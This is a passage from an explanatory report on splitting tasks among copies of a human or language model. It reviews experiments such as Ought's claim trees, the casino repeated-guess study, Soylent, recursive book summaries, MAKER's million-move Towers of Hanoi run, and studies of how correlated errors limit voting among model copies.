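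For each step, Ought sorted the judges' probabilities from lowest to highest and took the one at a chosen percentile. The step passed if that number was above a chosen threshold. Under a "weakest link" rule, a claim then counted as true only if every step passed. This rule makes it hard for a false claim to get through, since one alert group of judges can stop it, but it also causes true claims to be rejected. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, a sound argument with four steps fails 34 percent of the time.

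The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgments.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of approved claims that were true | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall: share of true claims approved | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy: share of all claims classified correctly | 55% | 65% | 69% |

(The counts behind the first two columns add up to 51 claims, so they seem to include two that Ought dropped elsewhere for lack of judgments.)

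At depth 2, the judges approved 11 claims, of which 10 were true, and rejected 14 other true claims. Their accuracy was 69 percent, a real but modest improvement over the 51 percent they would have scored by rejecting every claim. The difference between depths 1 and 2 is too small to be evidence that more splitting helped. Some depth-2 judges also had more text to read, which would have given depth 2 an advantage regardless of the splitting.

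All these figures probably make the results look better than they are. Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to approve as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80 percent. At depth 0, for example, judges had nothing to go on, and when they had to guess "true" or "false" they were right about only 20 of 51 claims. Yet the chosen setting gives them perfect precision, because it approves just two claims and both happen to be true. Two claims picked at random would both be true almost a quarter of the time.

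The setting in the table uses the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23 percent, so one judge with strong doubts could get a claim rejected. This suited these judges because they tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average judgment was above 50 percent even when the claim was false. Other settings do worse at depth 2, where accuracy falls to 59 percent with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent, and to 55 percent with the median and a threshold of 75 percent.

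Ought examined nine false claims that got through at one of the looser settings. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that something was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its charged reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Together they seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its politics. A judge could catch the error only by working out what evidence the claim needed and noticing that it was missing. The opposing expert couldn't point out the gap either, because rebuttals had to be quotations and the review had no sentence that showed it.

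Evidence spread thinly across a text caused a related difficulty. The words "kids" and "brats" in one review made a group of activists sound like high-school students. Small details elsewhere showed that they were adults, but no 200-character quotation could include enough of those details. Judges also rejected true claims for this reason, for example when a review conveyed its opinion over two paragraphs without stating it outright. A tree would miss the mismatched vehicle counts in the traffic report in the same way.

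Letting critics write rebuttals in their own words should help, as Ought suggests. It is less clear that smaller steps would help, because they leave each judge with even less of the background needed to notice a gap.

The study's baseline is also demanding. Ought treated as correct the judgment of someone who had read the review, which is about a page long. The depth-2 arguments needed an average of 32 judgments each to reach 69 percent agreement with that reader. Ought limited the judges to imitate cases where no one can read everything, but here one person reading for a few minutes would have done far better than the group.

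### Asking one person twice

In all these experiments, the workers differ in ways that copies of one person would not. Studies of repeated guesses avoid this by using guesses from one person. Averaged guesses from a crowd tend to beat most single ones, and in 2008 the psychologists Vul and Pashler proposed that this "wisdom of crowds" also works within one mind. If someone guesses a number twice, the average is usually closer to the truth than a single guess. *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, a later paper on the effect, describes the benefit as similar to that of asking a second person, but smaller.

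*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) shows how large the difference is. In 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a large transparent container, and offered €100,000 for the closest guess. The competition drew almost 1.2 million guesses over the three years, and each year about 60,000 people guessed more than once.

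The two researchers used the logarithm of each guess, so that guessing half the true number and guessing double it count as equally large errors. In 2013, players' first guesses had an average squared error of 3.12, and their second guesses 2.73. Averaging each player's two guesses reduced the error to 2.47, about a fifth lower than for the first guess. Each additional guess from the same person helped less. The average of ten guesses from one person was slightly less accurate than the average of one guess each from two people.

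To see why, split the error of a guess into three parts: a bias μ that everyone shares, a personal bias that differs between people with variance τ², and random noise with variance σ² that changes from guess to guess. The average of t guesses by one person has an expected squared error of

μ² + τ² + σ²/t,

while the average of one guess each from T people has

μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T.

Repeating a guess reduces only the noise. Asking more people reduces the personal bias as well. With unlimited guesses from one person, the two expressions are equal when T = 1 + σ²/τ². Once van Dolder and van den Assem had removed the effect of players learning over time, τ² was about twice σ², which makes T about 1.5. So one person could guess forever and still do worse than two people guessing once. (This is the same ceiling as 1/r in the formula for the effective number of votes, with a correlation of two thirds.)

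Waiting between guesses helps. The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they entered both at once and about 0.5 when they entered them several weeks apart. Players chose their own timing, so the delay may not explain all of the difference. Earlier papers also disagree about a 2014 replication, which Van Dolder and van den Assem cite as finding no benefit from delay and Fiechter and Kornell (2021) cite as confirming the benefit. In the casino data, averaging unlimited guesses from one person, with unlimited time between them, would be only as accurate as averaging single guesses from just under two people.

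That last case is the closest to copies of a human model, because a copy has no memory of what the others answered. If Hugh's guesses behave like the casino visitors', a thousand copies of him estimating the traffic in a city would do about as well as Hugh and one colleague. The ratio will vary with the task. A chess player's blunders may be mostly noise, in which case repetition would remove much more of the error. A model trained on many people could also do better if it answers as a different person on each run and reproduces the real differences between those people.

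Combining guesses from different people does not remove the bias μ they share. In 2015, the geometric mean of all 407,622 guesses (an average suited to guesses that vary by large factors) was 86 percent too high, and about half of the individual guesses were closer to the true value.

### Find, fix, verify

Corrections to a piece of writing are hard to put to a vote, because two people may change different parts of the same sentence. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) dealt with this by splitting the job into stages. It was an add-on for Microsoft Word that sent text to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. First, up to ten workers marked passages that needed attention, and the program kept any that at least a fifth of them had marked. For each of these passages, three to five other workers each suggested a correction. Three to five more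 then voted on the suggestions, and nobody could vote on their own suggestion.

The job was split into stages because some workers did too little and others too much when given all of it at once. One worker who was asked to proofread a paragraph full of mistakes corrected a single letter and stopped. Another, asked to reword a phrase, replaced one adjective with ten. Giving each worker one marked passage keeps them from choosing the easiest mistake or rewriting everything.

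Bernstein and colleagues tested the proofreader on five short texts with 49 errors. It found 33 errors and fixed 29 of them. Word's checker found 15, and the two together found 82 percent of the errors. Voting was very important because 28 of the 62 different corrections workers suggested were ungrammatical. The system also caught a grammatical mistake in the *Soylent* paper that eight authors and six reviewers had missed.

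Voting was less useful when Soylent shortened texts. Of 126 suggested cuts and rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters rejected 19 of these, but also 15 good ones. This lowered the share of bad suggestions from 29 to 20 percent, which a careful writer would still find too high. Separate workers also made cuts that didn't fit together. For example, one worker removed a phrase from a sentence, while another removed the bracketed explanation of a different phrase in the same sentence.

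So checking can make up for poor work when someone only has to pick one good correction out of several, but it helps much less when they have to judge every suggestion separately. It's uncertain how far this applies to copies, because the voters on Mechanical Turk were different people from those who wrote the corrections, while a copy of Hugh that checks another copy's grammar has the same gaps in its knowledge of grammar. The method was also expensive. Correcting one 49-word paragraph took 77 workers, 48 minutes and $4.76, and the crowd fixed eight of its nine errors. Bernstein and colleagues didn't compare the crowd with one good proofreader on the same budget.

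### Tasks that one person could do alone

None of Ought's experiments compared a group with an equally skilled person who had the same total time. The groups were small, and their members had little practice. Stuhlmüller, Ought's head, acknowledged that the early experiments were small and relied on people who already knew the research. People who know why someone would split up a question aren't necessarily good at doing it, and relay players needed several attempts just to learn to write for the next person. A developer could have Hugh practise for months before recording him, so his copies might do much better than these volunteers.

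The choice of tasks is a more serious limit. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a group, so they used puzzles and short texts that one person can handle in less than two hours. Splitting such a task adds all the overhead, such as reading, notes and lost context, but brings almost none of the benefit, which should appear when the work is too big for one person. The results therefore provide plenty of evidence about the overhead but very little about what a large tree could accomplish.

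The claim trees had only two levels, and Ought hoped eventually to use trees with five levels to judge claims about whole collections of books. If people did the work of the copies, Ought's example of a tree with 10,101 runs would take more than fifty times as many hours as the whole relay.

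## Experiments that split a task among many model calls

Ought found about a hundred programmers for its relay, but a developer with a language model can run millions of copies, so experiments with models can try much larger compositions. In most of them, though, the researchers supply the plan and test only how reliably the copies carry it out. The dispute over factored cognition is mainly about finding the plan, which far fewer experiments test.

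### Two early attempts to train on split tasks

The 2018 experiments on iterated amplification tested only execution, because the program that Christiano and colleagues used in place of a person was already written to split each of the five tasks. Besides the shuffling problem, the tasks were to work out a variable's value from a list of definitions that refer to one another, add up a function over every input that fits a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the label of the cluster that a point belongs to.

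The program never received a whole problem. It could look up single facts, such as whether two points had a direct link, and the answers were always correct. It had to query the model for everything else. The model received the whole problem on every call, so these experiments don't test whether a tree can work when no copy receives the whole problem.

The program's method for finding a route is the least obvious of the five. To choose the first step from one point to another, it asks the model for that step, then gets a second suggestion by asking again or by picking a neighbouring point at random. It asks the model how far each suggestion is from the destination and keeps the closer one. The program can pass its own question to the model unchanged because the current model always gives some answer, however bad, and the program only has to improve on it. In HCH, a person who passes on a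 question unchanged never gets an answer.

On the shuffling task, the program and its helper copies were more accurate than the model alone throughout training, because the model was still learning to reproduce their joint answers. Each joint answer took between 3 and 10 calls to the model. The composition's lead over a single call came from the program, whose author already knew how to solve the problem.

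The next study, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), used real people and a much messier task. It trained GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, to summarise whole novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so a fixed rule cut each book into chunks and the model summarised each one separately. The model then summarised 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries together, and repeated this until a single summary covered the whole book. Three rounds of this were enough for books of several hundred thousand words. For each summary, the model also received earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it the story so far.

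The human workers wrote summaries of single passages for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries to provide a signal for reinforcement learning. They never had to read a whole book, which Wu and colleagues estimate would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

People rated the finished summaries, and for about 5 percent of books the model matched the quality of human-written summaries. The others were mostly sensible but often left out important details or missed the broader context. The researchers give an example from Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, which was published too late to be in the training data. The best of the model's six summaries starts with Obama winning the presidency and leaves out his childhood and marriage. The best of nine summaries from a version trained only by imitation introduces a woman called Laura who has breast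 cancer, without explaining who she is.

A copy that reads only one chunk can't easily tell how much Laura matters to the whole book. The copies above it could in principle leave her out, but they see only summaries. Ought's judges had similar trouble with film reviews, where the importance of a sentence often depended on sentences they hadn't seen.

Overall, the version trained only by imitation, which is closer to a model of a human, did significantly worse than the version also trained by reinforcement. One possible reason is that copies higher in the tree read summaries written by other copies, and these summaries differ from the ones in their training data. Wu and colleagues noticed this problem but didn't measure it systematically. They found that more training on the lowest level usually improved the summaries one level up.

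The study has no single-copy baseline because a novel was too long for one GPT-3 call. The composition did something one copy couldn't, but this was partly because the copy's input limit was so short. The rule for cutting up the book also meant that nobody had to plan how to divide the task. That rule worked because the parts of a summary task are themselves summary tasks, and it wouldn't help with a question such as whether two chapters contradict each other.

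### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues ran the largest test of execution so far with MAKER, the system in which they used their lead-by-k vote. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models that write out all the moves in one run usually succeed with five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves, but almost never with many more disks.

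MAKER has each copy of the model choose a single move. The copy receives the rules, the position of every disk, the previous move and a method for choosing the next one. It replies with its move and the resulting position, which are passed to the next copy without any earlier history.

Meyerson and colleagues first tried several models on a sample of moves to estimate which could finish the whole puzzle most cheaply. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, because more advanced models cost far more and were not much more reliable on such small steps. They accepted a move only once it had a lead of three votes. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Without voting, even an error rate of one in a thousand would have produced about a thousand mistakes.

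The vote required at least three replies per move, so the run took more than 3.1 million calls. Even the shortest replies were about 256 tokens long, so the total output was roughly 800 million tokens or more. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that their choice of model saved thousands of dollars over other commercial models. Very few moves needed many votes, so nearly all of the cost came from the first three replies to each move.

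MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or doesn't follow the required format before counting votes. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 percent of the time. In one, the model stated early on that a disk with another on top of it was free to move, then contradicted itself repeatedly until it reached the 2,048-token limit. Such replies are rare, so discarding them barely changes the average error rate, but it matters more for moves that several copies of the model get wrong at once. Without the filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than would be expected if their errors were independent.

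An earlier check was too small to rule out a modest correlation between errors. Two runs on the same 10,000 moves had no errors in common, which suggested that errors were independent. But with an error rate of around one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors.

One move needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg's list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2. The copies that got the move wrong read this list backwards, so they thought disk 14 was on top and placed disk 13 on it. Some then recorded disk 13 at the start of the list and others at the end, so the vote counted these as two different answers. The correct answer would probably have won anyway, but if most copies had misread the list in the same way, the vote would have selected the wrong move and ruined the whole run.

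### What the researchers supplied

MAKER's prompt contains a complete method for solving the puzzle. The copy moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it. Otherwise, the copy makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. A few lines of code can carry out these two rules without a model.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They say they wanted to separate execution from insight, their term for coming up with a plan, rather than to produce the solution. They add that models often propose this same method when asked how to solve the puzzle, so the models didn't lack the knowledge. But the researchers also decided that one move should count as one step, what a copy needs to know to make it, and when two replies count as the same answer. All three decisions are easy for the Towers of Hanoi, where the current position fits on a few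 lines and contains everything that matters about earlier moves.

They call the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution to a problem that a single agent can't solve. The term is fair if the single agent has to write out every move itself. A model that could run code would need only one call, but the experiment allowed no tools.

Few real tasks are this regular. When Hugh assesses the traffic report, he can't sum up what he has learned in three short lists, and there is seldom only one correct next step. Still, MAKER shows that copies don't need to be very good to carry out an enormous plan if someone can divide it into small steps whose answers a program can compare. A faithful imitator of a careful person might manage it too, unless most of its copies misread the same list.

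### Why a single run loses its way

MAKER's copies start fresh at every move. To test whether that matters, one can give a single run the same kind of plan and let it continue from step to step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. The list stayed in view throughout, so the task required no outside knowledge or planning.

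All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no mistake. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, the number of steps it can complete with a 50 percent chance of success is

ln(0.5) / ln(p).

At 99 percent accuracy per step this comes to 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent to 693, so small improvements on single steps can make much longer tasks possible. The models did far worse than the formula predicts from their first-turn accuracy, because their accuracy fell as the run went on.

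Sinha and colleagues tested two explanations. A model might make more mistakes because the text is long, whatever it contains, or because the text includes its own earlier mistakes. They rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models completed more turns but were no less prone to self-conditioning.

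In measuring accuracy, Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't automatically count against later steps.

They suggest that self-conditioning arises because a model trained to predict the next word learns that text with many mistakes usually continues with more. This makes sense for an imitator of many people, because a page full of wrong sums was probably written by someone careless. The chess models described earlier similarly inferred a player's strength from the game so far. People carrying out a familiar routine, by contrast, often get better with practice. An imitator of Hugh alone should in principle copy this improvement, but only if its recordings show him working through long tasks.

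Starting a new copy for each step avoids the effect. A copy may receive a wrong total from the previous one, but not a long record of errors that it might continue. This advantage of splitting doesn't depend on the size of the task or on voting. Sinha and colleagues also combined the outputs of several parallel runs, but that didn't match the benefit of a larger model.

Reasoning models largely avoid this problem. Sinha and colleagues found that models that think before each answer were not affected by earlier mistakes. These models can also carry out more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions in one reply when it did not write out intermediate steps, while R1, a reasoning version of the same model, managed over 100. In September 2025, GPT-5 had the best result, at more than 2,100 steps, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 432.

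So for execution, a single run is a much stronger baseline when a reasoning system produces it. Fresh copies would probably help a human-imitating model more, because reasoning systems owe part of their skill to reinforcement learning. MAKER's experiment is consistent with this, since a small model without long reasoning was good enough once each call was given only the current position.

The running total is also unusually sensitive to errors. Every step is decisive, with none of the harmless filler that Arbuzov and colleagues find in ordinary text, and the task has no redundancy to help a model notice a mistake. An essay or a legal summary might suffer less from errors early in the same run.

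### Solved tasks that fail together

A model can also do worse when it has several unrelated things to do in one run, even if it has made no mistakes yet. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, gave models questions one at a time and kept those that a model answered correctly in three out of three attempts. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these questions into one prompt and asked for all the answers in order. ("Composition" in their title means joining tasks in a prompt, not joining copies.)

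On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all the models tested got worse. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when it received ten questions at once, and several smaller models lost more. Errors on individual questions were too rare to explain the drop. The models also had plenty of room, since the open ones could take in at least 131,072 tokens, 64 times as many as the model that summarised books, and most replies used less than a quarter of the space.

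The models seem to reason less about each question when a prompt contains several, even without instructions to do so. Li and colleagues measured how much open models wrote about each question before answering. With k questions in the prompt, the models wrote roughly k to the power m times as much per question as they did for a single question. The exponent m varied by model and data set, with a median of −0.54. At that value, each of ten questions gets about 29 percent of the reasoning it would get alone.

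Easy and hard questions lost about the same proportion. After the cut, models can still answer questions that need only a few lines of working, because they usually write more than necessary. They often fail on questions that need pages of working, which Li and colleagues call fragile. There was no substantial loss on two sets of questions that need little reasoning.

When questions shared a prompt, a given model mostly did worse on the same ones, whatever the others were. The correlation between a question's losses at different group sizes was 0.81 within one model, but only 0.24 between different models. A designer could therefore test which steps of a plan suffer from sharing a prompt and give each of those its own copy of the model.

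Using a separate copy for each task may work better partly because the copies do more reasoning in total. If ten questions in one prompt each get 29 percent of the usual reasoning, ten separate copies do about three and a half times as much. A fairer test would have the single run do as much reasoning as the ten copies combined, which might close much of the gap.

Li and colleagues put questions that the model answered less accurately when grouped with others into small groups, and the rest into large ones. On GPQA-Diamond, this used about a third fewer tokens than separate calls while keeping accuracy at the same level. Random groups of six used about 61 percent fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on average. Sorting the questions this way, though, required measuring beforehand how each one fared in groups. When the researchers had to predict this from a new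 question's wording, the token saving on GPQA-Diamond shrank to about 9 percent.

They also compared versions of one open model, OLMo 3 7B, from three stages of its training. The first stage trains the model to imitate worked examples, the second trains it on preferences, and the third uses reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. All three versions shortened their reasoning by similar amounts, but the final one lost substantially less accuracy as a result. One small model is weak evidence, but if this holds for others, a human-imitating model would lose more accuracy than the systems people use today and would gain more from separate copies.

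This could affect the copy at the top of a tree, which has to handle several threads in a single run. Suppose Hugh's imitator receives five replies about the traffic report, and one needs ten minutes of careful thought. The imitator may rush through that reply as it does the other four. Li and colleagues recommend that agents hand such steps to a helper that starts with a fresh context, but their experiments used only independent questions of the same type.

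### When the model has to find the split

In nearly all of these experiments, the model received its tasks ready-made. The table sorts them by who decided how to divide the work.

| Experiment | Who chose the split | What it tests | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five toy problems (Christiano and colleagues) | A hand-written program | Learning from a known plan | The model alone, and training on correct answers |
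| Book summaries (Wu and colleagues) | A fixed cutting rule | Doing the parts of a known plan | Summaries written by people |
| Towers of Hanoi (Meyerson and colleagues) | The researchers | Execution | One run that writes out every move |
| Running totals (Sinha and colleagues) | The researchers | Execution within one run | The same model with a clean record |
| Several questions in one prompt (Li and colleagues) | Nobody, as the questions are independent | Keeping up accuracy within one run | One call per question |
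| Multiplication (Meyerson and colleagues) | The model | Finding a plan and carrying it out | One call |

The multiplication experiment was a small follow-up to MAKER that used the same small model in every role. The system had to multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers, which is hard for a language model without a calculator. Several copies of the model each proposed a way to break the problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results, and other copies voted on the proposals. The system then handled each simpler problem the same way, down to a fixed depth of five, and copies voted again on how to combine the answers.

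Accuracy rose with the number of votes required, reaching 100 percent for five-digit numbers and 95 percent for six-digit ones. Since every split and every answer needed several candidates and several votes, one multiplication could easily take hundreds of calls. The baseline was a single call, so the result doesn't show that the tree was a better use of compute than one long run.

The multiplication experiment still goes further than the Towers of Hanoi one, because no one told the model how to divide the problem. But many textbooks explain long multiplication, and the model only had to recall a method and apply it consistently. Ought's worker did the same with 351 × 5019. Yudkowsky's challenge, however, was about problems for which nobody has written down a method.

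Voting on plans is also harder than voting on moves in a puzzle, because two good plans can look completely different and a step from one may be useless in the other. Meyerson and colleagues say a more general system would need, among other things, a way to match answers that differ in wording and a way to handle plans whose number of steps isn't known in advance. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split into small steps, or would take too much computation to split.

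Recursive language models, which researchers at MIT proposed in 2025, let a model decide how to split up a task that involves a very long text. A program stores the text outside the model's input, and the model writes short pieces of code to search it, print parts of it, or send selected passages to other copies of itself with a question. This resembles Ought's pointers, which let a worker pass on a document without reading it, except that the model can also search the document automatically.

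For the traffic report, a fixed rule would split the text by chapter, so no copy would see chapters 2 and 4 together. A model with search could instead collect every passage that defines a vehicle and give them all to one copy, which would detect that the definitions differ. But the freedom to choose the split helps here only if the model first flags the definitions as possibly important.

The search tools also complicate the comparison with a single copy. Code can count words or find a phrase in a million pages without mistakes, so a model with these tools might beat a single call without them even if it never called another copy. To measure what the extra copies contribute, a tester should give the single copy the same tools and compute.

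### Learning the parts and learning the whole

A composition needs copies that can do the parts of a task and someone to put the parts together. Developers might hope that a model trained on small, easily checked tasks will work out how to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this with operations on lists and other simple data structures. A part might be to insert the number 4 at a given place in the list 1, 2, 3. A whole task would be to carry out a series of insertions and deletions and give the final result in one reply.

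One version of a small model trained only on parts of tasks and another only on whole tasks, both with reinforcement and for the same number of steps. Training on parts improved performance on the parts but helped little with whole tasks, while training on whole tasks improved both. The gap between the two versions was larger when the model had to switch between insertions and deletions, and largest when it had to work out several branches separately and then merge them, as the copy at the top of a tree does. In that case, the version trained on parts was almost perfect on single operations but fell to near zero on longer whole tasks.

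He and colleagues explain this partly by the way errors compound over a chain of steps. A model may also meet situations in the middle of a long task that were rare in the separate parts it practised on. High accuracy on whole tasks, by contrast, guarantees high accuracy on any step that must be right for the task to succeed. If a model gets 90 percent of whole tasks right, and a wrong first step always ruins the result, it can get at most 10 percent of first steps wrong.

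The experiment tested only a single reply. The model trained on parts might do well if each operation went to a separate copy and a program passed the results along. If each copy were 99 percent accurate, for example, a chain of 30 would succeed about 74 percent of the time before any voting. A composition can make up for a model that knows the parts but can't combine them, as long as a program can do the combining. If combining them takes judgement, someone still has to teach a model to do it.

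The result is encouraging for iterated amplification, which trains the model on the group's final answers to whole questions. In the experiment by He and colleagues, though, a program could check every answer, whereas the amplified group may be wrong without anyone noticing. Imitation may also be a weaker way to learn such things. A model they trained to imitate worked solutions did well on tasks of familiar length but much worse on longer ones, where the version trained with reinforcement learning did better.

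These were mostly well-defined problems, tested on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). A small test on a more practical task, turning a user's request into calls to software functions, showed the same pattern. Training on single-call requests didn't carry over well to requests that need several calls, while training on multi-call requests worked for both.

Cohen complains that HCH provides no new human examples of the work done at the lower levels. The results of He et al. suggest that practice at the top can improve the lower levels too, provided that the work there uses the same skills. The gains were modest when their tests required skills that the training tasks didn't include, which supports Cohen in cases where the lower-level work is different in kind, like the spreadsheet in his example. A developer who wants good spreadsheets from the lower levels should probably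 record people making some.

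## Experiments on voting and shared errors

Voting worked for MAKER over a million moves because its copies rarely made the same mistake on the same move. When a task needs knowledge or judgement, copies tend to get the same questions wrong, often in the same direction, and researchers have measured how strongly their errors are correlated.

### Thirty estimates from one model

A Fermi estimate is a rough answer to a question whose exact answer nobody can look up, such as how many litres of paint a city uses on its road markings each year. Such questions are a good test of averaging because estimates that are too high can cancel ones that are too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected about 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the answers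 in teams of up to 30 copies and measured error in orders of magnitude.

Over all the questions, the errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Thirty copies therefore count as about 1.1 independent votes by the formula for the effective number of votes. For the median model, using a team of 30 instead of a single copy reduced the error by only 1.7 percent, and the largest reduction was 5.4 percent. If the copies had been as likely to guess too high as too low on every question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

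On any single question, the copies' answers varied independently around a wrong value. If a model's estimates for the paint range from 50 to 200 times the true amount, averaging more of them will still give a result roughly 100 times too high. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this tendency explained only about a sixth of the error that a model's copies shared.

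These were mostly small models, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning, so leading models may behave differently. Averaging helped more when the copies' answers varied more. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, the correlation was 0.73, and averaging 30 copies of one model cut its error by 22 percent, though the median model gained only 2 percent. For the Dutch casino's visitors, who did a similar task, the corresponding correlation was about two thirds, so a faithful imitator of one visitor might gain slightly more from repetition than these models did.

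Yes-or-no judgements show much the same pattern. Li and Hai had 28 models approve or reject items in four tasks: whether evidence supports a claim, whether a mathematical solution is correct, whether a program works, and whether an answer is true or a common misconception. They sampled each model three times at a temperature of 0.7. The median latent correlation between samples of the same model was 1.00, and the mean was 0.84. A majority vote of three samples reduced the average loss, which combines wrong approvals and wrong rejections, by only 0.001, compared with an average loss of about 0.6 across all their majority-voting committees.

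*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) comes closer to imitation. Language models voted in place of individual voters, five times for each voter. Claude cast the same vote all five times for more than 99 percent of voters, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 percent. For the group of voters that the models represented worst, five runs were no more accurate than one.

A purely imitative model's output would probably vary more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models' code varied less than the code in their training data, especially after training on human feedback. A faithful imitator should vary as much as whoever it imitates, so voting among its copies would have more random error to remove. Those errors would also make a single copy an easier baseline to beat.

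### Accurate copies that fail together

Some compositions can succeed even when most copies are wrong, as long as one copy catches what the others missed. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured how often this safeguard fails in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. In this version, each player secretly follows one of two conventions. In the first, a hint about colour means "play the newest of these cards" and a hint about a number means "keep these cards". The second swaps the meanings. Five language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred each player's convention.

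Three copies of a model observed each player. For GPT-5.4-mini, all three were wrong 3.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. For four Claude models, the ratio ranged from 4.7 to 18.6.

The models had evidence only about players who had received a hint. On those players, the error rate was 32 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, the least accurate model, and 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were all wrong 16 percent of the time, and three copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong 9 percent of the time. If the copies' errors had been independent, these rates would have been 3.4 and 0.15 percent. The three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were all wrong as often as 1.64 independent observers of the same accuracy would be, and the three copies of Opus 5.5 as often as 1.11. Copies of the more accurate model were therefore much less useful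 as a check on one another.

Most of this comes from difficulty, since some openings mislead almost any reader. Beaumaster and Schrater fitted a statistical model that accounts only for how hard each player is to read and how accurate each language model is. It predicts that copies fail together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The rest of the effect is specific to the language model and grows with accuracy. The two least accurate language models showed none of it, but copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as difficulty alone predicts.

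People also tend to make the same errors as each other. Beaumaster and Schrater found that three people labelling the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The figure was 2.7 times both for people judging emotions in video clips and for people forecasting world events. A vote among perfect models of different people would be subject to the same shared errors.

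### Different models, similar mistakes

Combining different models removes the errors peculiar to one of them, but the models still share many errors. Kim and colleagues took questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option. With 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. With 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

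Some of this agreement is expected, because writers of multiple-choice questions try to include a tempting wrong answer. But on the larger set, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, as was sharing an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

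Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among more than 100 open models. Their measure accounts for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right.

It isn't clear how much of the trend comes from the models themselves. A better model misses fewer easy questions, so more of its remaining mistakes are on hard ones, where different models may tend to give the same wrong answer. In the Hanabi experiment, difficulty fully explained the shared errors in teams of different models, and only copies of the same model shared more errors than difficulty could explain. The experiment covered only one task, and four of its five models came from Anthropic.

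Overlapping errors severely limit what a vote can add. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The three together therefore count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but that range does not come from people answering these 568 questions.

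Li and Hai found latent correlations of about 0.6 on average between open models from different families, but pairs differed widely. If every model were right 80 percent of the time, a majority vote with unlimited voters would leave between 21 and 90 percent of a single model's error over most of the range of correlations they measured.

### Questions that every model misses

Error correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models in a group are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently. All three might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none.

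Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the questions that every model got wrong. Neither voting nor any other rule that picks one of the models' answers can succeed on those questions. All 67 models, from 21 providers, missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. That is 5.2 percent, about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicts from the correlations between pairs of models.

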